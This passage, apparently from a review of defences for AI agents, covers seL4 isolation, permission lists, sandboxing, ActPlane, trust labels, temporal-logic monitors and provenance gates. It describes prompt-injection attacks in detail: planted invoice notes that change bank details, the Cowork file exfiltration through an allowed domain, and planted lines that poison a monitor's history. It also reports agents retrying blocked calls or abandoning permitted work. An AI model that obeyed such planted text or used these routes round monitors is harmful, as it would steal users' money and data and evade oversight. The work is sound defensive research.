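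The check can miss an unsafe combination if its list of connections is incomplete. Alhindi's system runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it enforces its permissions. Each agent and each tool is a separate program, and agents can call tools or pass text to each other only through connections that the designer fixes in advance. The check reads the same specification that seL4 enforces, so it covers every path the agents can use.

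An arrow shows only that text can travel, so Alhindi also tested whether an attack would work. The attacker's email came from a supplier's usual address and contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details before approving the invoice. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the bank details 7 times. In one run, it also changed the details of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because the agents had already approved each invoice with the old details, but later payments would have gone to the new account.

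Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser that uses no language model and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent, and the bank details stayed the same. Chromium recommends a similar step for complex files such as images, which an isolated process can convert into a simpler format before more privileged code reads them.

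A parser works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it could not help an agent that summarises customers' complaints. For that job, the firm would have to cut links between agents, or remove either private data or the power to act from every agent that the complaint can reach. The check also assumes that the parser works. It does not trace untrusted text through the parser, so the team would still pass if the supplier field accepted whole sentences.

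The check takes little computation because it only follows arrows, but describing the system is more work. With its drivers and other supporting software, the team becomes 22 isolated programs with 43 channels, and the full list of permissions is 60,207 lines long. Alhindi's software generates all this from a short file that names the agents, tools, links and labels. Whoever writes that file still has to choose the right labels. The team's structure must also stay fixed, so the check does not cover agents that create other agents while they work.

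*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a runtime check for coding agents. If an agent reads something sensitive and then writes a file, the file inherits a "sensitive" label. The check stops any other agent that reads the file from using the network or running arbitrary programs, unless an authorised step has removed the sensitive content. It doesn't need a map of the team in advance, but it has to track every read and write. The same labels could protect a single agent that works in two sessions, because a new session clears the agent's context but not the files it has written.

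### Limiting each agent to the functions it needs

Alhindi's best-known figure, a fall in successful attacks from 48% to 7%, comes from a separate experiment with single agents on AgentDojo. That experiment measured the effect of giving an agent only the functions its task needs, and did not test the check on teams.

The experiment ran 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings three times each. With every function available, 358 of the 747 attacks succeeded. When seL4 blocked all functions except those needed for the user's task, 52 succeeded. The model could still see the full list of functions and made 2,095 calls to blocked ones during the attacks, all of which seL4 refused.

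All 52 successful attacks used only functions that the task needed. In about half of them, the agent sent money to the attacker with the same function it needed to pay a bill. A list of permitted functions is a per-dimension limit, and it does not restrict who receives the money.

Some attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction, so the 7% depends partly on the model. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that always attempted the attack. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases with every function available, and in 67 of those 248 (27%) with the restricted list. The 27% is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with a fully compromised agent.

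Even 27% may be optimistic, because Alhindi took each list of functions from AgentDojo's own solution to the task. A company that had to choose the functions before knowing the task would probably allow more of them. All the tests used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, and other models may follow planted instructions more or less often.

The restriction's effect on legitimate work is unclear. Without an attack, the agents completed 68% of tasks with every function available and 58% with the restricted list. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

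An ordinary gate with the same lists would presumably have refused the same calls. Using seL4 should add confidence that a hijacked agent cannot get around the gate. Alhindi's prototype does not yet offer the full mathematical guarantee, because it ran on an emulated computer in a configuration that the proofs do not cover.

### Spera's theorem

Spera models such combinations more generally, using rules for which capabilities together enable another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains every capability that an agent starting with A can obtain under these rules. Spera's central theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe.

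The proof is the three-capability example mentioned earlier. To make it concrete, let u₁ be changing a supplier's bank details, u₂ paying a supplier, and f sending the firm's money to a stranger, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together enable f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe set only if at least one rule requires two or more capabilities together. If every rule had a single prerequisite, each capability in the closure of the union would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. The original set containing that capability could then have reached the same result alone. The Rule of Two corresponds to a rule with three prerequisites, in which input, access and action together enable serious harm.

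Spera's theorem adds little to the old observation that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Anyone who accepts the Rule of Two already has an example of this. The swap test also covers amounts such as prices and torques, which Spera's yes-or-no capabilities do not. At least two of the further results Spera presents as part of the contribution are wrong.

Spera claims that the number of capabilities an agent gains is submodular, which means that adding a capability never gains the agent more when it already has others. The three-capability example contradicts this, because an agent that starts with nothing gains one capability by adding u₂, while an agent that starts with u₁ gains two, u₂ and f. Spera relies on submodularity to guarantee that choosing the most useful capability at each step gives at least 63% of the best possible gain, so the guarantee fails too.

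The other mistake concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A fast way to recognise such a set is to calculate the closure of the whole set, then the closure of what remains after removing each capability in turn. For the Rule of Two, this takes four calculations, one for all three properties and one for each pair. Spera mistakenly claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take much longer, because there may be so many. If a forbidden result requires one capability from each of 20 pairs, there are more than a million such sets.

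Spera's test for a team pools all the agents' capabilities, as if each agent could use everything the others have. The test can therefore reject teams that Alhindi's check would accept. If the email agent had no link to the other four, its text could not reach them, but the pooled set would still contain input, access and action. The model can represent links through extra rules, such as "if untrusted text reaches the invoice agent, it reaches the coordinator". With a full set of these rules, calculating the closure gives the same answer as following Alhindi's arrows. However, someone has to write the rules, and a missing rule can make an unsafe team look safe.

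*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the model into the simplest form of Datalog, a database language of if-then rules, and proves the two equivalent. The example becomes a one-line rule that an agent with u₁ and u₂ also has f. Spera acknowledges that the connection between such capability rules and logic is classical. The main practical benefit is access to existing database methods. When a company adds or removes a tool, these methods can update the list of capabilities an agent could safely gain without recalculating the whole list. The paper also repeats the mistaken claim about minimal unsafe sets.

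## Coding agents limited by lists of allowed commands, files and domains

A coding agent often needs all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. To fix a bug, it may read a stranger's report, open private code, run programs and download packages. Developers rarely remove any of these abilities. They usually limit each one with a list of allowed commands, files or internet domains.

### Separate lists in Claude Code

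Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes rules that allow an action, refuse it or ask the user first. Each rule applies to one tool and usually to one property of its use, such as the text of a shell command, the path of a file or the domain of a web page. Rules that refuse or ask can instead match one of the tool's other inputs. Claude Code does not accept allow rules for these other inputs, because approving one input would not show that the whole call is safe. Two refusal rules block any call that matches either one, so they cannot block only the calls that match both.

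If the agent chains several commands together, Claude Code checks each one against the rules. It does this by comparing text, so a rule against a program does not catch every way of starting that program. Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. File rules cover the agent's own file tools and some familiar commands, but not a script that opens a file itself.

An optional sandbox closes many of these gaps. The operating system enforces it on every shell command and any process the command starts. Anthropic explains that the sandbox has two independent layers, one for files and one for the network. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords. All network traffic passes through a proxy, a program that checks the name of each destination against a list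 of allowed domains, which starts empty.

| List | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Command rules | The text of each command | Actions inside a script, or the same program started another way |
| File rules | Paths used by the agent's file tools and by familiar commands | Files that a script opens itself |
| Web rules | The domain of a page the agent fetches | Connections made by shell commands |
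| Sandbox file limits | Every file that a shell command or its child processes open | Misuse of a file the command may read |
| Sandbox domain list | The name of each destination | By default, the account, password and data in an encrypted request |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar design. Course slides from UT Austin describe one Codex setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval.

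Separate lists are useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This matters because users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that told it to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that compares actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch, because the employee had supplied the instructions. A limit on either files or domains could have stopped the theft.

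### Private code sent to an allowed domain

The lists offer less protection when an attack uses only permitted values. Suppose a company lets its agent run an upload program, read everything in a project folder and contact a code-hosting site. The agent is allowed to upload private code to the company's account on that site and a sample file to a public project there. If it uploads the private code to the public project instead, the upload passes every check because the program, the file and the domain are all on their lists.

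The agent could also upload the private code to an attacker's account on the same site, because none of the three lists covers accounts. A fourth list, of permitted accounts, would stop that upload, but private code could still go to the public project because the agent has a legitimate use for both accounts. The company needs a joint rule on which files may go to which account.

Anthropic warned in May 2026 that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. According to its guide to sandbox environments, an agent with any outbound network access can still leak whatever it can read.

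Outside researchers reported such a leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list of allowed domains. The list had to include Anthropic, because Cowork cannot work without contacting it.

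Anthropic fixed this with a joint rule on destination and credential. A new proxy lets a request through to Anthropic's service only if it carries the credential that Cowork issued for that session. The proxy runs on the user's machine, inside the virtual machine that isolates the agent, because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on a domain list as permission to use every function available at that domain.

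Claude Code has similar joint rules for some common tasks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing code. The agent holds only a limited credential. The proxy adds the real one only after checking the limited credential together with the content of the request, such as whether the agent is updating its assigned branch. The sandbox can also restrict a password to particular domains. Commands receive a placeholder, which the sandbox's proxy replaces with the real password only in requests to those domains. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which it does not do by default.

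### Rules that span several actions

Some joint rules link actions taken at different times, such as a ban on external email once an agent has read a secret file. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested their own gate, which checks one command at a time, on three cases that spread a dangerous action over several commands. The gate detected none of them.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how often developers want rules of this kind. They found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's actions in 64 popular software projects that include written instructions for coding agents. A gate could check 29% of these statements from a single event, such as one command or one file access. Another 16% depended on several events, but 81% of the projects had at least one statement of this type. The rest concerned the contents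 of files or the agent's reasoning and style.

A typical example is the rule "run the tests before committing", where committing means saving a change to the project's history. The tests must succeed after the latest edit, because an earlier run did not test the agent's later changes. Other researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events.

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built, enforces these rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can write a script that commits a change, give it a harmless name and run it. A gate on the agent's tool calls receives only the request to run the script. But the kernel has to start git when the script calls it, so a gate in the kernel can check the commit.

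ActPlane also uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever that data may have influenced. A process that reads a secret file gets the file's label and passes it to any process it starts and any file it writes. A rule can then stop every process with that label from connecting to the network, even if several programs handled the data in between.

### How well ActPlane worked

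To test the system, Zheng and colleagues selected 38 rules from 15 of the projects. Twenty of them, such as a ban on deleting files in a certain folder, could be checked from a single event, while the other 18 required a record of earlier events. For each rule, a coding agent produced five sessions to replay. Two obeyed the rule, though some of these were meant to look like violations. The other three broke it, one directly, one through a script and one through a file that appeared harmless.

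The tests compared ActPlane with three gates that check tool calls. One uses a language model to check each call, one searches the text for patterns, and the third, FIDES, tracks labels between tools. The tests also compared ActPlane with a version that gave a generic refusal instead of explanations. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its decisions.

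| Gate | Violations caught and corrected, out of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with generic refusals | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three gates on tool calls. The size of this gap depends on the mix of test cases. Two-thirds of the violations took an indirect route, so a gate that caught every direct violation and nothing else would have scored 33%. All the gates did about equally well on direct violations. The result is therefore strong evidence for checking below the level of tool calls and weaker evidence about joint rules, although Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane's lead was larger on the 18 rules that span events.

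The agent corrected itself far more often when ActPlane's refusals included an explanation. It did so in 86 of 88 cases when the refusal named the broken rule and described how to comply. With generic refusals, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent corrected itself after only 31% of them.

ActPlane disrupted 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, or 24%. That rate would be high in daily use, although the sessions deliberately included borderline cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 errors to rules that were too broad. Broad rules may not fully account for the errors, because ActPlane disrupted only one compliant session when it gave generic refusals. Some of its explanations may have led agents to abandon permitted work.

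A wider test used 361 office and personal tasks that invite an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behaviour in 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

ActPlane slowed the work only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's work and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, a much heavier workload. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. These measurements involved no rule violations, so they exclude the time an agent takes to recover from a refusal.

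Writing the rules takes more thought, because 95% of those that span events leave out information a gate needs, such as which command runs a project's tests. Zheng and colleagues had a language model read each project and fill in these details. This cost about three cents per rule, compared with the roughly $11 they estimate for a software engineer. When the model revised its rules after seeing the violations it had missed, detection rose to 94.7%. But this was measured on the same test sessions, so new violations could well be harder to catch.

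An agent can also write rules for itself while it works. Those rules may be worthless if an attacker takes control of the agent, but the agent cannot weaken any rule loaded before it started.

ActPlane does not read the contents of files or messages, so it could not have told the attacker's account from the user's in the Cowork attack. It could have stopped the theft by blocking all network access once the agent had read a private file, but this would also have cut Cowork off from the service it needs to work.

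*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the agent's code before it runs. Private data arrives in a sealed container, and the agent may process it only with functions that cannot write files or use the network. The agent can therefore summarise a private contract but cannot send it anywhere. In the paper's experiments, agents completed tasks about as well with these restrictions as without them. However, the agent has to write its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and a developer has to provide a suitable interface for each tool.

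### Separate labels for trust and sensitivity

Labels can also be too crude. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* compared three gates on 12 attacks and 12 legitimate coding workflows, each with five steps.

The first gate was stateless. The researchers gave it an ideal set of lists, containing only the tools, programs, folders and domains that the legitimate work required. The second gate added a single flag, which it set when an agent read anything sensitive or anything from outside the project. After that, the agent could not edit files, run programs or use the network. The third gate kept separate labels for trust and sensitivity.

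| Gate | Attacks stopped, out of 12 | Legitimate workflows blocked, out of 12 | Median time per step, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless lists | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Single flag | 12 | 10 | 286 |
| Separate labels | 12 | 0 | 267 |

Four of the 12 attacks got past the stateless gate. In one, an archive contained a file that would unpack outside the permitted folder. In another, the agent saved an executable program as an ordinary project file. A stateless gate could catch both by inspecting file contents, which this one did not do. The other two attacks depended on earlier steps. In one, a malicious bug report led an agent to run a permitted program. In the other, a secret passed from one agent to another before leaving through a permitted domain. Only these two attacks show a need for a gate that keeps a record of earlier steps.

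The single flag stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless. Ten legitimate workflows began with outside text, such as a bug report or a contributor's comment, and the gate blocked each one when the agent tried to edit code or run tests. Only two workflows, which used no outside text, could finish.

The flag treats two dangers as one. Text from a stranger may contain hostile instructions, so the gate should limit what the agent does after reading it. A secret may be trustworthy, but the gate should still limit where it goes. The third gate therefore gives each agent and file two labels, one for trust and one for sensitivity. Trust has four levels, from best to worst: trusted, sanitised, derived and untrusted. Sensitivity is either public or sensitive. When an agent reads a file, it takes the worse of its own label and the file's label for both trust and sensitivity. When it writes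 a file, the file takes the worse of the two in the same way.

A bug fix shows how the labels move:

| Step | Agent's trust label | Agent's sensitivity label | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts work | Trusted | Public | Anything its task permissions allow |
| Reads a stranger's bug report | Untrusted | Public | Inspect local files |
| Turns the report into a structured summary | Derived | Public | Edit code and run tests without network access |
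| Edits the code | Derived | Public | The same, and the edited file is now "derived" too |

The agent can finish the repair, but it cannot run arbitrary commands or send anything over the network. If it opened a file of passwords, its sensitivity label would change to "sensitive". Cleaning up the bug report's text could improve the trust label, but only an authorised step could clear the sensitivity label.

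The sensitivity label also stopped the two-agent attack, because it followed the secret through a shared notes file. The gate did not need to recognise the secret, which the first agent had encoded.

Updating and checking the labels took about 24 microseconds per step, whether the sequence had 10 steps or 50. Other checks, such as inspecting files, took the rest of the 267 microseconds.

The summary is the weakest point in the bug-fix example, because it raises the trust label from "untrusted" to "derived" even though a language model can repeat a hostile instruction from the text it summarises. If a false bug report contained a request to weaken a password check, the summary could repeat it, and the gate would allow the edit. The labels would keep the agent off the network, but a developer would still have to notice the bad code before using it.

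The test was also small, and the researchers who built the system wrote the cases. The system blocked none of the 12 legitimate workflows, but even if those were a random sample of real work, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. The steps were scripted, so the summary always came at the right moment. A live agent might omit the summary and get stuck.

A separate test used 252 single actions, of which 132 were attacks and 120 were legitimate. The system at first blocked 124 of the attacks, and it blocked all 132 only after the researchers added five rules for the attacks it had missed. It refused none of the legitimate actions. For comparison, the researchers asked a language model with 4 billion parameters, running on a local computer, to approve or block each action. That model blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the legitimate actions. Because the model was small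 and its prompt was simple, the researchers expect a leading model to refuse far fewer.

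## Recorded agent attacks replayed against rules that remember history

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of an agent that manages a bank account. In both runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the user's inbox, look up past transactions and send a payment. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to the supplier's account listed in the transaction history. In the second, the transaction history is the same, but an attacker's email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the payment goes to an account number that appears only in that email.

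The two runs differ only in where the payee's account number came from. A gate that limits which tools the agent may call has to treat them alike, and so does a single flag that restricts an agent once it has read outside text, because both agents read email before paying.

The swap test shows that a rule must check the payment and the user's history together to separate safe payments from unsafe ones. Suppose one user's history lists a plumber, another's lists a florist, and the agent pays each on behalf of the matching user. Swapping the two payments sends each user's money to an account that the user has never dealt with.

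### Rules about earlier events

Kekatos and colleagues write such rules in a first-order version of temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular values, such as one payee. Their rule for payments is:

always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

The arrow means "requires", and "once" means at some point so far, so a transfer to p is acceptable only if p has already appeared as a known payee. If the rule didn't refer to p, it could require only that some known payee appear before any transfer. The attacked run would pass that weaker rule, because the agent's lookup returned the supplier.

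A monitor checks the rule by going through a log in order. Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor, MonPoly. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) explains that MonPoly treats each event as a small database that a rule can query. For the payment rule, a monitor needs to keep only a list of known payees. The list is empty after the agent reads the inbox and contains the supplier after the lookup. When the agent sends money, the monitor flags the transfer if the payee is not on the list. Whether the payee is on the list is a derived attribute, like the running total of a budget.

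The logic also allows time limits. In one example, an agent may export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails 48 hours after it.

A programmer could enforce any of these rules with ordinary code, but in the logic each rule fits on one line with an exact meaning, and the same monitor can check all of them. The checks also take little computing power. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events a second in these tests and used no more than 14 MB of memory.

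### Five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues first tried five rules meant to work for any agent. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program sorted the agents' tool calls into these types by looking for keywords in the tools' names.

The researchers replayed logs that other groups had published and ran no agents themselves. The logs include AgentDojo's records of GPT-4o working without any defence. These cover 6,680 runs with a planted attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 runs with no attack.

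They also used the 483 attacks from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), each a chain of two to six tool calls. Every call except the last is harmless by itself. In one chain, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original because the archive contains a copy, and then deletes all archives to free up space. Li and colleagues used a language model to plan the chains, then ran each one in a simulated environment to confirm that it worked. They did not test the chains against monitors that check whole sequences.

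| Logs | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC chains, at the harmful last call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% | 67.7% to 75.7% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% | 68.0% to 72.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% | 22.0% to 37.8% |

Two other monitors, one of which uses an algorithm mathematically proved correct, flagged the same number of STAC chains. This confirms the calculation but not the quality of the rules. STAC contains no harmless chains, so it cannot show how many false alarms the rules would cause.

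The rules flagged 29% of benign AgentDojo runs, and a gate that blocked that much legitimate work would be hard to use. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review instead. The rates also vary widely between settings. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because most of the work involves making payments. In travel booking, they flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

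In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it. But a legitimate step in the user's own task may have triggered some of these alarms, so they do not show that the rules detected the attack.

### Why the history made no difference

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo logs contains an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" was always false and each rule flagged every action of its type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. The rules were written to use history, but on these logs they worked as a per-dimension limit on the type of action.

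Only six of the STAC chains contain a call that looks like an approval. In one, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a confirmation tool and then deletes something. The deletion was the harmful step, but the monitor accepted it because the general rule counted any earlier approval in the same chain, regardless of what the approval was for.

Sorting tools by keyword also caused errors. An early version treated "ack" in a tool's name as short for "acknowledge", but "Slack" contains the same letters, so adding a user to Slack counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this and a similar mistake, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other reasonable ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates of 69% to 80% and flagged 26% to 44% of benign runs.

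The logs also lack timestamps and record only the order of calls, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. MonPoly gave the intended verdicts on these logs, which shows that the logic can express such rules but doesn't show how many real attacks the rules would catch.

### Requiring a known payee

The payment rule does use history, because AgentDojo's logs often record who received a payment and which accounts appeared in earlier results. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with a general rule that flags every payment. They made a similar comparison for an office assistant, where the history-based rule flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared in the user's contacts, calendar or similar records.

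| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, every payment | 79.2% (75.7% to 82.3%) | 44.0% (26.7% to 62.9%) |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1% to 73.6%) | 24.0% (11.5% to 43.4%) |
| Office, all data sent out | 42.5% (38.3% to 46.8%) | 15.2% (7.6% to 28.2%) |
| Office, unknown recipient | 39.2% (35.1% to 43.5%) | 10.9% (4.7% to 23.0%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The banking figures come from 576 successful attacks but only 25 benign runs, so the fall from 44% to 24% means 6 false alarms instead of 11. The office figures come from 518 attacks and 46 benign runs.

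Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models and defences. The payment rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged and flagged no new ones. They report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but the p-value adds little, because a rule against some payments can never flag more runs than a rule against all of them. The size of the drop in the share of runs flagged is more informative. The median drop across 22 models without defences was 8 percentage points, so GPT-4o's drop of 20 points is at the high end.

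The benign runs may also include some unusual requests. Debenedetti and colleagues gave AgentDojo's banking setting 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, 25 in total, and its office setting 40 and 6, 46 in total. These totals match the numbers of benign runs, so Kekatos and colleagues probably counted runs in which the user directly requested what an attacker would normally plant. One attacker goal that Debenedetti and colleagues describe is a payment to an unfamiliar account, with a note naming the user's music streaming service. The payment rule would flag this payment even if the user had asked for it. If such requests caused most of the six false alarms, the rule would interrupt ordinary banking less often than the 24% false-alarm rate suggests.

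A practical version would need to accept payees that the user names, and Kekatos and colleagues propose asking for explicit confirmation of any new payee. It would also need to improve on the remaining general rules, because the full set, including both history-based rules, still flagged 24% of benign runs across the four settings, down from 29% before.

### Why the logs contain no approvals

An approval is a reply to a proposal, so the user can only give one after the agent has proposed something. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the logs contain no approvals for any method to find.

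For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 logs from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents in retail and air travel. The benchmark's instructions require an agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order or booking.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the action concerned | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

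For STAC and τ-bench, Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages for phrases that grant permission. In τ-bench, every approval they found came after an agent message with no tool call, as expected if the customer was answering a proposal. The shortage of approvals is therefore a flaw in the attack logs, not in agent logs in general. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection. They call for a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

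Even that would not settle how to stop attacks like STAC's. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the attacker gives the agent its instructions, perhaps through a stolen account. Someone who asks an agent to delete every archive will also approve the deletion, so either someone else would have to approve it or the rule would have to check the action's effect, such as whether it removes the last copy of a document.

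### A history that an attacker can write to

The payment rule is only as reliable as its list of known payees. The original monitor recognised a payee by the format of the text, so planted text that resembled an account record could add the attacker to the list. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one such line to each attack that the rule had flagged. The rule then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of 403 banking runs, and the email rule accepted the attacker's address in 99% of 203 office runs.

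They fixed this by tying each value to a lookup that the agent had made. An account now counts as known only if it appears in the response to that lookup. Text in an email is not a lookup response, whatever its format, so none of the planted lines worked. The banking rule still flagged 403 of the 576 successful attacks and 6 of the 25 benign runs, so the change had no measured downside.

The weak rule and the strengthened rule gave identical results on the original logs. A history-based rule can therefore score well on a benchmark even if an attacker can easily defeat it, unless some of the benchmark's attacks tamper with the history.

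The strengthened rule has been shown to resist only this kind of tampering. It would fail if an attacker took over the service that answers the lookup, or got a false entry into the genuine records. The rule also treats anyone who has sent the user money as a known payee. Counting only accounts the user has paid before would be safer.

### Tracking where each value came from

A value's origin, or provenance, also matters for actions besides payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PACT, a gate that gives each argument of a call a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role.

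Fan and colleagues prove that a gate cannot separate the legitimate run from the attacked run with one trust requirement for the whole call. In the legitimate run, the recipient comes from the user and the body from the web page. In the attacked run, both come from the web page. A gate that blocks every call containing untrusted text stops both runs, and a gate that tolerates untrusted text allows both. PACT separates them by treating the recipient's origin and the body's origin as two attributes, each with its own limit.

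With correct information about origins, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. In live AgentDojo runs, it had to work out the origins itself. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped all 27 attacker goals, but 24 of them also failed without any defence, so this is limited evidence of better security. PACT more clearly reduced the agent's usefulness, from 59.8% of tasks completed without it to 46.4% with it. CaMeL, an earlier defence that Fan and colleagues describe as judging whole calls, also stopped all 27 goals, but the agent completed only 30.9% of its tasks.

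Finding the origin of a value is the weak point. PACT's automatic method was right 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. Tracking also has to continue across steps, because untrusted text can otherwise pass through another tool and lose its label. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% for this reason when PACT did not keep origins between calls.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a similar method that builds a graph of the whole run, with an arrow from each source to every argument it supplied. If a value's source is missing from the graph, the system treats the value as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value, and treats two or more as a sign that someone is trying to disguise where the value came from.

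### What a log needs to record

A gate can only apply such rules if its log contains the necessary information. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the tool, its arguments, its output and whatever later used that output, all linked in one chain. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | Rules they make possible |
|---|---|
| Actor, tool, action | Limits on who may do what |
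| Object, recipient | Rules about a particular file or payee |
| Source, trust domain | Rules about where a value came from |
| Approval ID, session ID | Approvals tied to one action, and contacts that must predate the session |
| Timestamp | Expiry of consent, and limits over a period, such as daily spending caps |
| State before, state after | Rules about effects, such as keeping at least one copy of a document |

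AgentDojo's logs identify a recipient in 39% of runs and an object in 36%, and contain no information about approvals, time or state. Software that runs an agent has all twelve pieces of information when the agent calls a tool, so recording them should be easy. The approval field will still be empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

### What happens after a refusal

Replaying a log shows whether a rule would have flagged a run, but not what the agent would have done next if the rule had stopped it. The agent might ask the user for permission, give up, repeat the same call or find another route to the same result. Blocking an attack at one step may therefore not prevent the harm, and a false alarm may only lead the agent to ask the user a short question.

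Attackers can adapt too. Debenedetti and colleagues warn against testing defences on a fixed set of attacks, because a defence can easily stop those attacks and still fail against new ones. With the same goals and the same model, one phrasing of their attack succeeded 4% of the time and another 58%.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a gate with history-based rules on live agents, using τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and five versions of the language model Qwen. Their rules can require, for example, that an agent look up an order before changing it. An approval covers only one action with the details shown to the customer, and the agent can use it only once.

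| | No gate | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | none | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out properly | none | 34 | 48 |

Agents often repeated a blocked call, especially when the gate's refusal included no explanation. Explanations reduced repeats, but agents still met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9% of cases. The coding agent in ActPlane's tests corrected itself far more often after an explained refusal. The Qwen models were fairly small, which may account for part of the gap. Some blocked actions also had no acceptable version, so giving up was the right response.

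The fall in completed tasks was statistically significant only when the gate gave no reasons. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a customer's records or services, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, while with the gate no such calls went through.

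## Harmful tasks split across requests, sessions and accounts

A history-based rule can use only the steps recorded in its own log. Each of STAC's chains ran as one sequence of calls, so a single log held every step. In a decomposition attack, however, someone asks a language model for help with parts of a harmful task in separate conversations or from separate accounts, then combines the answers elsewhere. People split cash deposits in a similar way to avoid a bank report, but a bank can at least add up the amounts.

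### Safe and unsafe groups of requests

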